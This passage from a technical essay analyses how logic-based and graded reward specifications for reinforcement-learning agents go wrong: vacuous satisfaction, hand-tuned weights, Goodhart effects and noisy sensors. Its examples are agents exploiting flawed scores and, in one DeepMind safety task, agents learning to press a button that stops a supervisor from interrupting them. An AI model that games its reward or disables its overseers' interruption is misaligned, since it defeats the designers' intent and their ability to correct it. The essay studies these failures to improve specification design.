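He trained 50 agents on each of three rewards and compared each agent's vacuity with that of agents that performed about as well. Agents rewarded only at the end for satisfying the formula had vacuity scores 0.24 higher on average. Agents rewarded for changes had scores 0.17 lower, and agents trained on the grid's own reward showed no clear difference. Both routes receive the same reward, so these agents weren't exploiting anything. But the form of the reward influenced which route they took, even though the formula and the best policies were the same.

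Bacchiani's formulas are only true or false. With a robustness margin, an agent can score higher by avoiding the trigger than by triggering the rule and complying. This is because the margin of "if A then B" is the larger of B's margin and the negative of A's margin, and the latter grows as the agent moves away from the trigger. Take the clause "if act, then reset", where "act" means being within 0.5 of a switch and "reset" means being within 0.5 of a reset point. A robot that goes right up to the switch and then visits the reset point can earn at most 0.5 on this clause. A robot that always stays at least 3 away from the switch earns at least 2.5.

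The minimum rule often hides this difference, because another clause has a lower margin. If the goal clause has a margin of 0.2, both robots score 0.2. But a robot that stops 0.4 from the reset point scores only 0.1 on the "if" clause, so it can raise its overall score from 0.1 to 0.2 by never touching the switch. Degrees from 0 to 1 limit the advantage of staying far away, since the clause reaches 1 as soon as the trigger is completely false, but a robot that avoids the trigger still scores 1 on that clause.

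Whether this is a fault depends on the trigger. The best way for a robot to satisfy "If coffee spills, wipe it up" is never to spill coffee, and a designer would be glad to see that clause hold vacuously. But a robot should not be able to satisfy "If a customer orders, deliver the order" by blocking the shop's door. A designer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether it would be fine if the trigger never happened. If not, the formula needs another clause that requires the trigger. Li and colleagues' toaster formula includes such a clause. It requires the robot to open its gripper if it reaches the slot, and also to reach the slot eventually.

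Vacuity can also matter when avoidance is harmless during training. In a taxi task, every agent that Bacchiani trained avoided the situation that triggers a maintenance warning, so none showed that it would return for maintenance. If warnings can also come on for other reasons once the taxi is in use, nobody knows how these agents would respond.

Bacchiani advises designers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or to retrain towards it, and to add scenarios that force the trigger. Forcing the trigger in tests is sensible, but preferring a policy that triggers the clause by itself is not always wise, because for the coffee clause it would mean choosing a robot that spills.

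### Testing whether a clause influenced training

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, training again and comparing the two agents may not show whether the clause shaped the original agent's behaviour. Suppose every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, and some policy satisfies the original with probability 1. That policy then satisfies the weaker formula with probability 1 as well. If the reward depends only on satisfaction, no policy can do better under either formula, so the same policy is optimal for both.

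Training with and without the clause can therefore lead to the same agent. If the agents differ, they may have happened to settle on different but equally good policies. The proof doesn't extend to margins in general, because margins also rank the policies that satisfy a formula, and removing a clause can change that ranking.

Bacchiani then checked 173 published task specifications, which contain 4,526 parts that one could weaken. He flagged 3,482 because weakening them gives the same result as weakening some other part, so an experimenter couldn't tell which part was responsible. He flagged 1,297 because the whole formula can't hold without them, which makes the vacuity test trivial. Some parts have both problems, and only 631 passed every check of this kind. He trained no agents on these specifications, so the figures show how often the weakening test would be unreliable, not how often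 agents satisfy clauses vacuously.

A better experiment uses two formulas that can't both be satisfied. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the act square and 50 to avoid it, and both groups could earn the same reward from the grid itself. Every agent learned its own formula, and the squares the two groups visited differed far more than chance would explain. Specifications can therefore have a measurable effect on training, provided that no single policy is best for both formulas.

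In another of his results, formulas did better than a hand-written reward. In a DeepMind safety task, the agent can press a button that prevents a supervisor from interrupting it. Agents trained on the supplied reward learned to press the button in 47 of 50 training runs, whereas agents trained on a formula that included "always, button not pressed" never did. The supplied reward contains no penalty for pressing the button, so the formula did better because it stated the requirement.

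### The hand-set numbers return

Most of these repairs add numbers that a designer has to choose, which is what formulas were supposed to avoid. In Adalat and Belardinelli's graded specification for Acrobot, the weights on the formulas are 50 for height, 10 for speed and −1 for time, while the true-or-false version gives only 10 for height. Weights like these can determine which behaviour earns the most reward. Adalat and Belardinelli's weights for the cart are 2 for position and 4 for balance, so a cart halfway to the goal with its pole upright earns 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5 per step. A cart at the goal with its pole tilted halfway to the limit earns 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. Swapping the weights gives the first cart 4 and the second 5, without changing either formula.

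Each of the three parts of Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward has its own scale. In the hazard task, setting the safety scale to 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave satisfaction rates of 20%, 64% and 72%. Varying the scale for changes in the margin gave rates between 47% and 76%. The scale for parallel progress had no effect because they had switched that term off for tasks with safety rules. They acknowledge that using the specification effectively requires additional tuning.

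Defenders of graded specifications can reply that these choices are few, visible and separable from the formula. The claim that they are few is the weakest part of this reply. The weighted sum for the arm with one goal has only two weights, while Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's reward has three scales and a discount factor. However, a plain margin needs no weights if all its clauses use comparable units, and this saves more work the longer the formula is.

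Graded specifications also make only some of their trade-offs visible. A weight written next to a formula is easy to find and question. Switching from metres to centimetres, adding brackets to an averaged "and", or using two mismatched discount factors can change the agent's preferences just as much, but these choices are harder to notice because they don't look like weights.

A better argument is that the scales can be separated from the test of success. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's lower bound on the chance of success holds for every choice of their scales, so a designer can tune the scales freely and then use the original formula to count how many test runs succeed. If the scales are bad, the count will be low. A designer who uses the weighted sum for the arm has to write a separate test to get such a count. The argument doesn't work for Adalat and Belardinelli's cart, because its two formulas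 rank the carts differently and only the weights determine which cart did better. The weights are therefore part of the task the designer has set, so a wrong weight makes the specification wrong.

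## Does picking the highest score also pick the largest error?

Even when a designer chooses the formula, units and weights carefully, the score can be slightly wrong for every policy, too high for some and too low for others. Picking the policy with the highest score favours those whose scores are too high, an effect called regressional Goodhart. How much harm this does depends on how large the errors can get and how the scoring rules combine them.

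To calculate the effect, write the score as

M = G + ξ

where G is how well a policy meets the intended goal and ξ is the error. Suppose that G and ξ vary across the candidate policies with normal distributions centred on zero and with variances a and b. Suppose also that they are independent, so that a policy's worth gives no hint about its error. For any number k, the covariance of G − kM with M is a − k(a + b). This is zero when k = a/(a + b). For these normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so with that k the average of G − kM is zero whatever M is. Therefore

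expected G, given M = a/(a + b) · M

If worth has a variance of 1 and error has a variance of 0.25, a policy that scores 3 has an expected worth of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The other 0.6 is expected error.

The top scorer usually doesn't have the largest error. The table shows the average result of drawing policies at random and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Policies to choose from | Highest score | True worth of that policy | Its error | Largest error among all the policies |
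|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Selecting harder for a high score makes the score more misleading, but it also finds better policies. If all errors were like this, optimizing a proxy would bring less improvement than the score indicated, but it would not be dangerous.

### Where the errors come from

Only errors that differ between policies affect which one is chosen. Adding 5 to every score, for example, doesn't change the ranking. Graded specifications and hand-written rewards are both subject to sensor errors. In *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2022) divide these into an offset that is the same in every reading and noise that changes from one reading to the next. They point out that almost all monitoring algorithms for signal temporal logic treat the readings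 as exact.

Other errors come from the designer's choices. If the task requires the arm to stop within 0.15 of its goal, a limit of 0.2 overrates every arm that stops between 0.15 and 0.2 away. A membership function or limit fitted to data can be wrong in the same way, like the "Upright" limit that accepted pegs about to fall over. Giving one requirement too much weight overrates policies that do well on it. A formula whose clauses have comparable units avoids the errors from weights, but not those from sensors and limits.

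Training averages the score over many runs, which cancels much of the noise that is new in each reading. Luck matters more when someone trains 20 agents, tests each in five runs and keeps the best. Averaging doesn't remove the errors from wrong limits and weights, because they push the score the same way in every run. A formula's operators can also turn noise that would otherwise average out into a persistent error.

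### "Eventually" collects lucky readings

The following example is constructed. The arm rests at a true distance of 0.4 from its goal for a whole run of 200 steps. Each distance reading has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reading below 0.2 requires the noise to be two standard deviations too low, which happens at 2.3% of steps. The chance that it happens at least once is

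1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The specification "eventually within 0.2" is scored as satisfied in about 99% of runs, although the arm never gets near the goal. But the average of the 200 readings is typically off by only 0.1/√200 ≈ 0.007. A hand-written reward that adds up distances benefits from this averaging.

An "always" clause errs the other way because it takes the worst reading. An arm that keeps a true gap of 0.2 from an obstacle registers as clear throughout in only 1% of runs, and it needs a gap of about 0.39 to do so in 99%. An agent trained on this clause will be too cautious and may avoid openings that are wide enough.

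Joining the two clauses with "and" can make training focus on the wrong one. On average, the best of 200 readings is about 0.27 better than the true value and the worst is about 0.27 worse. An arm 0.4 from the goal and 0.3 from an obstacle then has an average goal margin of about 0.07 and an average obstacle margin of about 0.03. Because the obstacle margin is lower, the obstacle clause appears to limit the score, even though the arm is clear of the obstacle and has not reached the goal.

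The results change if the error is the same in every reading. The table compares the two cases for the arm at a distance of 0.4. In the last column, each sensor has one offset, drawn with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Measure | New noise at each step | One shared offset |
|---|---|---|
| "Eventually within 0.2" registers as satisfied | 99% | 2.3% |
| "Eventually always within 0.2" registers as satisfied | 2.3% | 2.3% |
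| Typical error of the average reading | 0.007 | 0.1 |

With a shared offset, repeated readings give "eventually" no extra chances of a false success, and averaging no longer helps. But the 2.3% is now the share of sensors that report a false success in every run, while the rest never report one. Real sensors usually have both shared and independent errors, and Finkbeiner and colleagues call dependence between errors the rule rather than the exception.

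"Eventually always" does better than "eventually" under new noise because it depends only on the last reading, not on the luckiest of 200. This protection disappears if the agent can end the run itself, since it can wait for a lucky reading and stop. A formula can also require the arm to be near the goal for a minimum number of steps, and *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) adds an operator for this. If the formula requires 20 steps within 0.2, the arm at 0.4 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing under new noise. A shared offset can still make the arm pass.

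### From a biased reading to an exploit

An inflated score isn't necessarily exploitable. If the noise is the same everywhere, "eventually" adds about 0.27 to the margin of every resting arm, so moving closer to the goal still pays. The trouble starts when the noise depends on what the agent does. Suppose a badly lit corner lies 0.4 from the goal, and the noise there has a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of 200 readings is then about 0.82 too low on average, which gives these expected margins:

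- at the goal: 0.2 − 0 + 0.27 = 0.47
- in the corner: 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.82 = 0.62

A well-trained agent will wait in the corner. These sums allow negative distance readings. If the software sets those to zero, the corner and the goal both score 0.2, and the agent has no reason to prefer the goal. A score based on the average distance would still rank the goal higher, so in this case the formula is easier to exploit than a hand-written sum.

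Experiments have produced similar behaviour. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and has only an estimate of the chance that each cell contains gold. One method for tracking the robot's progress treats every dig as independent evidence. If the estimate for a cell is 30%, this method puts the probability of having found gold after k digs there at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The correct probability stays at 30%, because every dig in one cell gives the same metal.

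Mining robots trained with this method dug in the same cell again and again. In a cleaning task, agents often waited in the foyer without entering the kitchen, while their estimate that the chores were done kept rising. A method that counted only the first dig in each cell led the mining robot to try several cells instead. In all these experiments the training reward depended on what had really happened, so the agents acted on a false belief and did not exploit their reward. But if a designer scored "eventually found gold" by the robot's belief, digging repeatedly in the same cell would exploit the reward.

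### When the error has heavier tails than the goal

With normally distributed errors, a higher score still means a better policy on average. This can fail when extreme errors are more common than extreme successes. In a second constructed example, G has a standard normal distribution and the score equals G, except that a glitch adds 100 to the score of one policy in 1,000, regardless of how good the policy is. The table gives the average worth of the policies whose score exceeds a threshold.

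| Score must exceed | Average true worth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.00 |

Choosing policies by score works up to a threshold of about 2. Above that, policies whose scores are accurate become rarer than policies with the glitch, and eventually choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove results of this kind for several distributions. They mostly assume that the goal and the error are independent, and they examine the correlation between the score and the goal among the highest scores. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation fades as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. When the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, so that very large errors are not very rare, the correlation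 becomes negative. In this case, the expected goal first rises with selection, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been without selection.

A high overall correlation between the score and the true goal offers little protection against picking a large error. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb, choosing anything narrower than the top 14% can be counterproductive at a correlation of 0.99, and safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995.

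In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and name the outcomes by what happens to the goal as the score rises:

- Benign: the score becomes less and less informative, but the goal still rises towards its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the goal falls to its minimum.

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more broadly, for any case where further optimization harms the goal.) Normal errors are benign in this sense, and the glitch is weak.

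If the goal and the error are normal with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome remains benign as long as the goal varies more than the error, but otherwise it may not. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse policy on average, even though the error has no heavy tail. This could happen if fooling the sensor takes time away from the task.

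In their example of the strong form, the error is heavy-tailed, the goal cannot fall below zero, and the worst policies are the most likely to have large errors. The expected goal then falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold on the score and b now measures how quickly large errors become rare. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4. The lighter tail does more harm here because it makes a large error an even stronger sign of a bad policy. Predicting the harm therefore requires knowing which policies tend to have large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

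### Bounded degrees and unbounded margins

A degree always lies between 0 and 1, so no single reading can dominate the score. If the intended goal also lies between 0 and 1, the error is at most 1 and has no heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) confirm in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure they study, in which the score grows without limit but the goal doesn't improve. They add that the bound can misstate the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with a bounded reward has no reason to take huge gains or losses into account.

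A bounded score doesn't guarantee a bounded error either. If a robot scores 1 for a tidy room while doing damage worth −1,000, the error is 1,001. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that in such cases the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. The error and the goal therefore can't be independent, and theorems that assume independence don't apply. The risk depends on whether policies that do great damage can also get high scores.

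Some margins are bounded above, such as 0.2 − d, whose true value never exceeds 0.2, but a margin for speed or clearance can grow as far as the environment allows. The operators determine how much an extreme error affects the score. Suppose each of two measurements has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a glitch that adds 100. A weighted sum or an "or" is hugely inflated if either glitch occurs, which happens about one time in 500. Under "and", both must occur, which happens one time in a million. "Always" gives similar protection against a glitch that lasts a single step, while one such step is enough to inflate "eventually".

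The minimum rule therefore protects against heavy-tailed errors, unlike a plain weighted sum, but only if the clauses fail separately. If one bug in the simulator corrupts both measurements, joining the clauses with "and" is as vulnerable as adding them.

### What training does to these assumptions

The theorems about thresholds apply to choosing from a fixed pool of policies, but a learner keeps making new policies that resemble the best-scoring ones. A glitch that one random policy in 1,000 triggers can become common during training. The score's errors also stop being independent of behaviour, because the agent can shift towards behaviour that the score overrates. Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

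They give an example that resembles the badly lit corner. Policies of middling worth, between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other policies have no error. The errors average zero at every level of worth and none has a heavy tail. Yet as the threshold rises without limit, the expected worth of the selected policies approaches only 1, because almost every very high score comes from a middling policy with a lucky error. If the errors were independent of worth, it would keep growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but policies with a worth close to 1 need the least luck to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.)

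El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a case in which the optimized system changes what it is measured on. A recommendation algorithm shows content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose an algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest measured value, 61,099, has a true value of 986, while the best candidate has a true value of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this simplified model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the highest-scoring candidate can be very bad even when the measure correlates well with the goal.

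### Can Bayesian correction fix it?

A known correction for regressional Goodhart is to replace each score with the best estimate of the goal given that score. In the normal case, this means multiplying the score by 0.8, so a score of 3 becomes 2.4. The estimate is then right on average, even for the winner. But if every score has the same kind of error, the correction shrinks them all by the same factor, so it doesn't change which policy is picked.

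Choosing by estimated true value instead of by score improves the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one policy scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 4. Their estimated true values are 2.4 and 0.8, so the designer should choose the policy with the lower score. In a more striking case from Demski and Garrabrant, true values have a variance of 1, and the score is the true value plus or minus 10 with equal odds. A score of 11 then almost certainly comes from a true value of 1, and a score of −7 from a true value of 3.

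To apply the correction, a designer needs to know how common each true value is and how the sensor errs. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do this for atoms. In one example, an office has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines, and the sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a machine. When it reports coffee, the probability that there really is a machine is

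(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

False alarms make up a third of the reports because the robot spends most of its time in cells without a machine.

This figure can go out of date as training changes the policy. If a new policy reaches a machine at only one step in 1,000, the same report is right 9% of the time, so a designer would have to keep re-estimating the starting probability. Parac and colleagues also assume that the probability of each event depends only on its own sensor's current reading, and that the agent always knows for certain when it has completed the task. Their experiments therefore test learning with noisy atoms, but they don't test whether the correction stops an agent from exploiting a noisy final score.

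For "eventually", the designer needs a model of how errors at different steps are related. The mining robot example shows that correcting each reading separately isn't enough. For the arm at rest, such a model would combine all 200 readings and estimate that the distance is close to 0.4. A formula shows which atoms need correcting, but its minima and maxima make the calculation harder than for a weighted sum, where the expected total is the sum of the expected terms.

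Those who don't trust a probability model can use limits on the error instead. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) checks whether any true path consistent with a robot's readings would have been safe. In its warehouse example, a monitor that checks each step separately accepts two borderline positions. No single calibration error could make both positions safe, so a check of the whole run detects the violation. This method still requires correct limits on the sensor's error.

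Demski and Garrabrant argue that Bayesian correction is often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the true situation is among those the model allows. The glitch illustrates the second problem. A designer who knows about it can correct a score of 100.7 by subtracting 100, but one who assumes normal errors with the variances used earlier will shrink the score to about 81 and still prefer the policy that earned it to every honest one.

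## What do membership functions and margins reward at extreme values?

A score can be accurate in every ordinary case and still fail in states its designer never considered. Someone who draws a membership function for "near" or "balanced" checks that familiar cases get sensible degrees. Training then favors the states with the highest degree, whether or not they resemble anything the designer checked. If the function assigns too high a degree to some unfamiliar state, a strong enough learner will find that state. This is called extremal Goodhart, and it can happen even when the errors in familiar cases are small and have thin tails.

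Fitting the function to data does not solve the problem if the data are ordinary too. Atasever and colleagues, for example, set their limits from successful robot runs, which leave out the odd behaviour that a stronger learner might discover. Demski and Garrabrant relate regressional Goodhart to interpolation, which estimates values between known points, and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, which estimates values beyond them. They also doubt that a probability model can predict the problems with a proposal that an optimizer selected because it scores well under the model.

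In an unfamiliar state, a membership function may keep rising even when the word it represents no longer applies. It may also stay at 1 across states that differ greatly in ways people care about. Or there may be no settled way to apply the word, so nobody can say what degree would be right.

### A cart that overshoots its goal

Adalat and Belardinelli's cart has to balance a pole and move to a goal at position 2. As printed, the degree to which the cart is "at the goal" is

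position / 2

for positions above 0.01, and 0 otherwise. This is sensible between 0 and 2, but the track continues past the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the documentation of the standard task, the cart starts near 0, and an episode ends if the cart goes beyond 2.4 in either direction. At the edge of the track the atom is therefore 1.2, on a scale that is supposed to end at 1, and "not at the goal" has a degree of −0.2. The paper's own definitions require every atom to lie between 0 and 1, so the missing limit is probably an oversight.

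The table compares this atom with three alternatives. The true-or-false atom and the hand-written position term, which Adalat and Belardinelli added to the standard reward, come from the same paper. The position term is 1 within some tolerance of the goal and falls evenly on both sides, reaching 0 at a distance of 2.4. The table uses an assumed tolerance of 0.1, as in the true-or-false atom.

| Position of the cart | Graded atom as printed | Graded atom clipped at 1 | True-or-false atom | Hand-written term |
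|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 1.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 2.4 | 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |

The printed atom is highest at the edge, where the true-or-false atom counts the cart as having missed its goal.

Whether overshooting pays depends on how well the agent controls the cart. With the paper's weights of 2 for position and 4 for balance, a cart with an upright pole earns 2 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 6 per step at the goal and 2 × 1.2 + 4 × 1 = 6.4 at the edge. But a cart that goes over the edge earns nothing more. If it earns r per step and has a chance q of going over at each step, its expected return with the paper's discount factor of 0.99 is

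r / (1 − 0.99 · (1 − q))

ignoring the limit of 500 steps per episode. At the goal, with no risk, this is 600. At the edge it exceeds 600 only if q is below about 0.00067, or one step in 1,500. A clumsy agent therefore does better to keep away from the edge, while a skilled one gains by moving past the goal. The flaw is harmless until the optimizer becomes good enough to use it, which is why weak agents are a poor test of a score.

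The published results do not show whether any cart overshot. The hidden measure of task completion averages the same two atoms, so under the formula as printed, a cart at the edge with an upright pole would score 110%. A cart that balanced its pole perfectly without leaving the start would score 50%. Agents trained on the graded formula averaged 33% over training, so they probably spent little time balancing near the edge.

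The exploit also depends on the weighted sum of formulas. If the designer joined the two requirements with "and", the score would be the smaller of the two degrees. Since "balanced" never exceeds 1, the extra 0.2 for position would not raise the score.

Clipping the atom at 1 also removes the incentive to overshoot. Adalat and Belardinelli do this elsewhere, for the car's progress towards its flag in Mountain Car and for the height of the pendulum's tip in Acrobot. But a clipped atom gives the cart no incentive to return once it has overshot, because every position from 2 to 2.4 scores 1, including one at the edge of the track.

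### Full marks for very different states

A membership function that levels off at 1 often describes a concept correctly. In Zadeh's example, 500 is "much greater than 1" to degree 1, and five million cannot belong to that class any more fully. But a function used as a score also ranks the states the agent could choose, and the degree to which a state fits a description does not necessarily measure how valuable that state is.

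Suppose a car is "clear of pedestrians" to degree 1 at 2 metres or more. If it passes a child at 2.1 metres, the degree is 1 whether it is driving at 10 kilometres an hour or at 100. The atom is correct in both cases, because the car is clear of the child, but the faster pass is more dangerous. If another clause rewards an early arrival, the agent will drive fast, and the pedestrian clause won't lower its score for doing so.

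One could avoid the flat top with a function that keeps rising without ever reaching 1, such as d/(d + 1), where d is the distance in metres. But this would again reward going to extremes. Moving from 10 metres to 100 raises the degree from 0.91 to 0.99, so an agent with nothing else to gain would do it. Like the flat function, this one also depends only on distance, so it doesn't account for the car's speed.

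Adding an atom for the neglected quantity works only if the formula uses it properly. In Mountain Car, Adalat and Belardinelli add an atom that rewards forward speed before the goal and slowness from the goal onwards, because they want the car to stop there. The formula applies "eventually" to this atom, so it keeps the atom's highest degree so far. A car that has hit its top speed on the way already has a degree of 1, so stopping at the goal doesn't raise the degree. This hardly matters in the standard task, because the episode ends at the flag, but it would if the goal were elsewhere on the slope.

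### Words with no settled application

Membership functions are designed for borderline cases. Treating their grades as degrees of truth offers an answer to the paradox of the bald man. A man with one hair is bald, and adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, so every man would have to be bald. According to a degree theory of vagueness, each added hair makes "he is bald" slightly less true. If the degree of truth falls by 0.00001 per hair, nobody notices a single step, but 100,000 steps take it from 1 to 0.

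Membership functions solve a problem in the middle of the scale, between the clear cases at either end. But optimization seldom stops in the middle. It pushes towards the end where the degree of membership is 1, and sometimes into situations that don't belong anywhere on the scale.

Waismann (1968), in *Verifiability*, first published in 1945, distinguished vagueness from open texture. People use vague words such as "heap" and "pink" inconsistently. They may use "gold" consistently, but it still has an open texture, because a new kind of case could leave them unsure whether to call something gold. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), he first presented the idea in this essay. As Margalit summarizes the reasoning in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can determine how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot envisage all of them. Waismann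 was arguing against the theory that a sentence has meaning only if one can verify it completely.

A robot could run into open texture even with a plain word like "grasped", which is in the vocabulary that Atasever and colleagues give their vision model. Suppose a designer measures "grasped" by how close a mug is to the gripper and how closely it follows the gripper's movements. If the robot carries the mug with its handle hooked over its wrist, the atom returns a degree near 1. It is unclear whether this counts as grasping, because people have never needed a rule for it. Redrawing the curve between a loose grasp and a firm one doesn't help, because the mug on the wrist is not a case between the two.

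Atasever and colleagues guard against a related problem. If a video shows something important that the vocabulary has no word for, the model must report the gap rather than invent a word. This can reveal a missing word, but not that an existing word will later be applied to a case it was never meant for. The model also examines the video before training starts, so the check cannot cover strange behaviour that training may produce.

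*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate semantic points from epistemic ones. A word having no settled application to a case is different from people not knowing whether it applies. For a designer, though, the result is much the same, because in both cases the agent trains on a definite number that nobody has thought about.

A designer could also define "grasped" as whatever the atom measures. The formula would then have a definite meaning in every case, but the designer would still have to decide whether they want a robot to carry mugs on its wrist. A person who saw the robot do this could decide then, whereas the atom would already have returned its degree. The mug example is invented, and it is hard to say how often training reaches such situations, though they are probably more common with words like "tidy" or "helpful" than with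 "within 0.2 metres".

### Margins with and without a ceiling

Robustness margins have no fixed scale, so whether an extreme state can earn an extreme score depends on the atom.

| Atom | Margin | Highest possible margin | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 0.2 metres of the goal | 0.2 − d | 0.2 | no limit |
| pole within 0.209 radians of upright | 0.209 − \|angle\| | 0.209 | set by the angle's range |
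| farther than 2 metres from a pedestrian | d − 2 | no limit | −2 |
| speed above 0.1 | speed − 0.1 | set by what the body can do | set by what the body can do |

Putting "not" in front of an atom swaps its highest and lowest margins and reverses their signs, so the margin for "not within 2 metres" has no upper limit.

Suppose the only requirement for a self-driving car is "always farther than 2 metres from every pedestrian". If the car stays in a garage 50 metres from the nearest person, its margin is 48. If it drives through town and passes someone at 3 metres, its margin is 1. So the car gets a higher margin by not driving. The atom is accurate, since the parked car is clear of pedestrians, but the formula doesn't require the car to go anywhere.

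"Always" limits this incentive in one respect. Its margin is the lowest value over the whole run, including the first moment, so a car that starts 3 metres from a pedestrian can't get more than 1 by racing away. With an unbounded atom, the formula therefore encourages the car to stay still, whereas a hand-written reward that added up the distance at every step would encourage it to race away.

Adding the clause "eventually within 5 metres of the destination" penalises a car for staying in the garage. If the destination is 3 kilometres away, a car that never leaves now scores 5 − 3,000 = −2,995. The clause also caps the whole score at 5, because the score is the smaller of the two margins and the destination margin cannot exceed 5. Clearance beyond 7 metres therefore adds nothing to the score. In general, a formula joined by "and" can never score more than the lowest of its clauses' ceilings.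 That limit doesn't apply to "or", which takes the larger margin.

Below the ceiling, the score still distorts the agent's choices somewhat. If the car stops exactly at its destination, a route that passes 3 metres from someone scores 1, and a route that stays at least 7 metres from everyone scores 5. The agent prefers the second route even if it is 40 kilometres longer, unless the designer adds a time limit.

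In Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's hazard task, a simulated point must get within 0.5 of a target and always stay more than 0.5 away from hazards. The target clause caps the formula's score at 0.5, so being more than 1 away from the hazards adds nothing. Their safety penalty is also zero whenever the point is more than 0.5 away from the hazards. Before the full task, their method trains on a curriculum of easier stages, one of which uses only the hazard clause. In that stage, the point gets the highest possible score if it never gets closer to a hazard than it was at the start, for example by staying where it is. This is harmless only because a later stage adds the target.

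### A wide margin against a sure success

Even when a margin is accurate for every run, its average can favour the wrong policy, as Krsmanović and Finkbeiner concede for random environments. Suppose one policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.1. Another succeeds with a margin of 1.0 in 60% of runs and fails by 0.1 in the rest. Leaving out the safety penalty, their expected margins are

- the reliable policy: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10
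- the risky policy: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × (−0.1) = 0.56

Training on the expected margin picks the policy that fails in 40% of runs, and it would pick one that fails even more often over the reliable policy. A policy that succeeds by 1.0 with probability p, and otherwise fails by 0.1, has a higher expected margin than the reliable policy whenever p − 0.1 · (1 − p) > 0.1, or p exceeds about 18%.

Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's lower bound on the chance of success doesn't reveal the mistake. If the highest possible margin is 1, the bound is 10% for the reliable policy and 56% for the risky one. Both bounds are correct, since the real success rates are 100% and 60%, but anyone who compared the bounds would wrongly choose the risky policy.

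How bad this choice is depends on what the limit stands for. If a designer picked "2 metres from pedestrians" as a rough guide, missing it by 0.1 matters little, and a policy that usually leaves much more room may well be preferable. But if the limit is the edge of an obstacle, missing it by 0.1 means a collision, even though the margin is the same in both cases.

A ceiling on the margin reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The arm's margin cannot exceed 0.2, so a policy that succeeds in 60% of runs and fails by 0.1 in the rest has an expected margin of at most 0.08, below the reliable policy's 0.10. If it succeeds in 80% of runs, however, its expected margin can reach 0.14, which again beats the reliable policy.

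### What caps and thresholds cost

A designer can lower the ceiling further by capping the margin. With a cap of 0.1, the reliable policy still scores 0.10, while the risky one drops to 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. An upper cap removes little of the learning signal, because a failing agent's margin still rises as it improves, up to the limit and slightly past it. The agent does lose the reason to build a safety buffer larger than the cap, so the cap should be no lower than the buffer the designer wants.

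An upper cap still leaves failures uncapped, and one rare but very deep failure can then outweigh many successes. Capping both sides, at c and −c, fixes this. If every run succeeds or fails by at least c, the expected score of a policy with success rate p is

c · p − c · (1 − p) = c · (2p − 1)

which ranks policies by how often they succeed. But this cap does remove learning signal. With c = 0.05, an arm that comes to rest 0.25 from its goal gets the same −0.05 as one that rests 1.5 away, so it learns nothing from covering most of the distance.

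A true-or-false threshold ignores the size of the margin. If a run earns 1 for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is the probability of satisfaction, and the reliable policy scores higher, 1.0 to 0.6. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner's experiments show how much harder such a reward can be to learn from. They trained 20 agents with each method for two million steps and tested each agent on 100 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes that satisfied the specification, for a reward of 1 on completing the task, a reward derived from an automaton, and a reward based on the margin without a curriculum.

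| Task | 1 for completion | From an automaton | From the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
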